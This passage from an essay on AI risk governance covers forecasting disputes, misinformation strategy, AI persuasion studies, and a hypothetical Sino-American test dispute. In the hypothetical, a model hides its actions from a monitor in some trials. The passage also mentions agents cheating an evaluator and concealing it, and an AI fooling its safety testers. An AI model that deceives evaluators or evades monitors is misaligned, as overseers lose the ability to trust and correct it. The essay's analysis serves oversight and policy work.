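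The groups agreed far more about the distant future. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of their dispute was therefore about how fast AI would change the world, which can be tested sooner. In an earlier tournament by the same institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached gold in July 2025. The superforecasters had underestimated the pace more than the experts, though both had underestimated it, but success in a mathematics contest is weak evidence about whether AI will escape control.

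Twenty-two people picked for their strong views can't represent everyone, and they had not seen the AI agents of 2026. A new round could use better questions. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* describes one dispute that suits this method. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects an AI to be able to fool its safety testers before the testers realize it is unsafe, while the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects weaker systems to give themselves away first. OpenAI's agents cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it and were found out, which fits Goertzel's view, but nobody can count the agents that were not found out. The two sides could agree to plant known deceptions in a set of models and measure how many the testers catch.

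They would also have to agree on who judges the result. Critics who distrust METR's donors won't change their minds because METR says the answer is yes. But a skeptic who helps choose the judge and then rejects the result has to explain why in public. Someone who only wants delay has a good reason to refuse such an agreement, but so does an honest person who can't yet think of a fair test.

### Public argument

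In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Seth Baum says he thinks preventing false beliefs is better than correcting them, because people keep using information they know to be wrong. He first suggests educating prominent people before they speak. His example is the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who said that as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build human-like general AI, although a survey had found 45 such projects, including one at Harvard. Baum also suggests damaging the reputations of those who spread misinformation, organizing against institutions that spread it, and steering journalists toward constructive debates.

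This advice works for claims as plainly false as Pinker's. But Baum warns that many claims about superintelligence are unsettled, and that some will only later turn out to be misinformation. Damaging the reputations of people who doubt extinction forecasts would punish honest skeptics and confirm the suspicion that the field doesn't tolerate dissent. His advice to make people aware of expert agreement has the same limit, because experts largely agree that more research is needed but not on how likely a catastrophe is.

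Since Baum wrote in 2018, AI has become good at persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did, and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and others on about 77,000 people in Britain, which the UN panel cites, the methods that made AI models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This puts a scientific panel, which has to be accurate, at a disadvantage against opponents who care less about accuracy.

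An AI company could in theory slant its own chatbot's answers about AI risk, and more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something similar with 3,160 people. A chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy for eight weeks moved their opinions by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 21. Hidden slant therefore seems less dangerous than open persuasion, at least on subjects where people already have opinions. The effect could be larger on how to evaluate an AI agent, because few people have firm views about that.

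AI can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent for at least two months. Corrections may therefore work better than Baum feared when they address a person's own reasons. The UN panel could offer a chatbot that uses its reports to answer questions, though it would have to run on some company's model, and readers would have good reason to ask which company's.

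### A disputed finding between rivals

Suppose American and Chinese experts jointly test a leading American company's newest model. The model hides its actions from a monitor in 10 of 200 trials, or 5 percent. The experts report this to both governments. The company answers that the trials were artificial, and that its own staff ran 20 realistic ones and saw nothing wrong.

The company may be honest, but its answer is weak. If the model hides its actions in 5 percent of trials, there is about a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) that 20 trials will all look clean. A 95 percent chance of catching the model at least once requires 59 trials. Few officials will do this calculation, and newspapers may report that experts disagree.

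The experts' joint signatures help from the first day, because each government can question its own experts about the test records. This works only if the company let both groups of experts see the records, which no current law requires. The panel's conflict-of-interest declarations also matter that day, because the company's supporters will already be looking for undisclosed ties.

SB 53 does little in the first two weeks. The company doesn't have to report the concealment as an incident, because the law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. The company would have to report the same behavior within 15 days if it happened in ordinary use and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The ban on misleading statements probably doesn't cover a report of 20 real trials either. If the company had run 400 trials and picked the cleanest 20, a safety employee who knew and was willing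 to come forward could report this to the attorney general with legal protection.

A repeat test could settle the factual question within weeks. The Health Effects Institute resolved the dispute over Harvard's air pollution study this way, with a team that neither side controlled. But without terms agreed in advance, the company can argue for months about what counts as a realistic test. Beijing may also suspect that Washington is using the argument to gain time, and let Chinese developers continue. Testing both countries' leading models under the same conditions would reduce that suspicion.

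Either government could still stop the process by calling the matter military, because the UN panel is allowed to assess only nonmilitary AI. Armies would have an obvious interest in a model that hides its actions while breaking into networks.

Over the following months, Europe could provide evidence that neither rival controls. The EU's scientific panel, appointed by the European Commission in June 2026, can alert regulators to systemic risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). If the company sells the model in Europe, the regulators can then demand the company's documents and test the model themselves. American investigators could also subpoena the company's records, but the Chinese government would not see them.

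A lawsuit might reveal whether the company's executives believed their own objection, but only years later, when the company would have replaced the model several times. Of these defenses, only the repeat test could both settle the facts and finish before the next release, so the two governments would need to agree on its terms before either knew whose model would fail.
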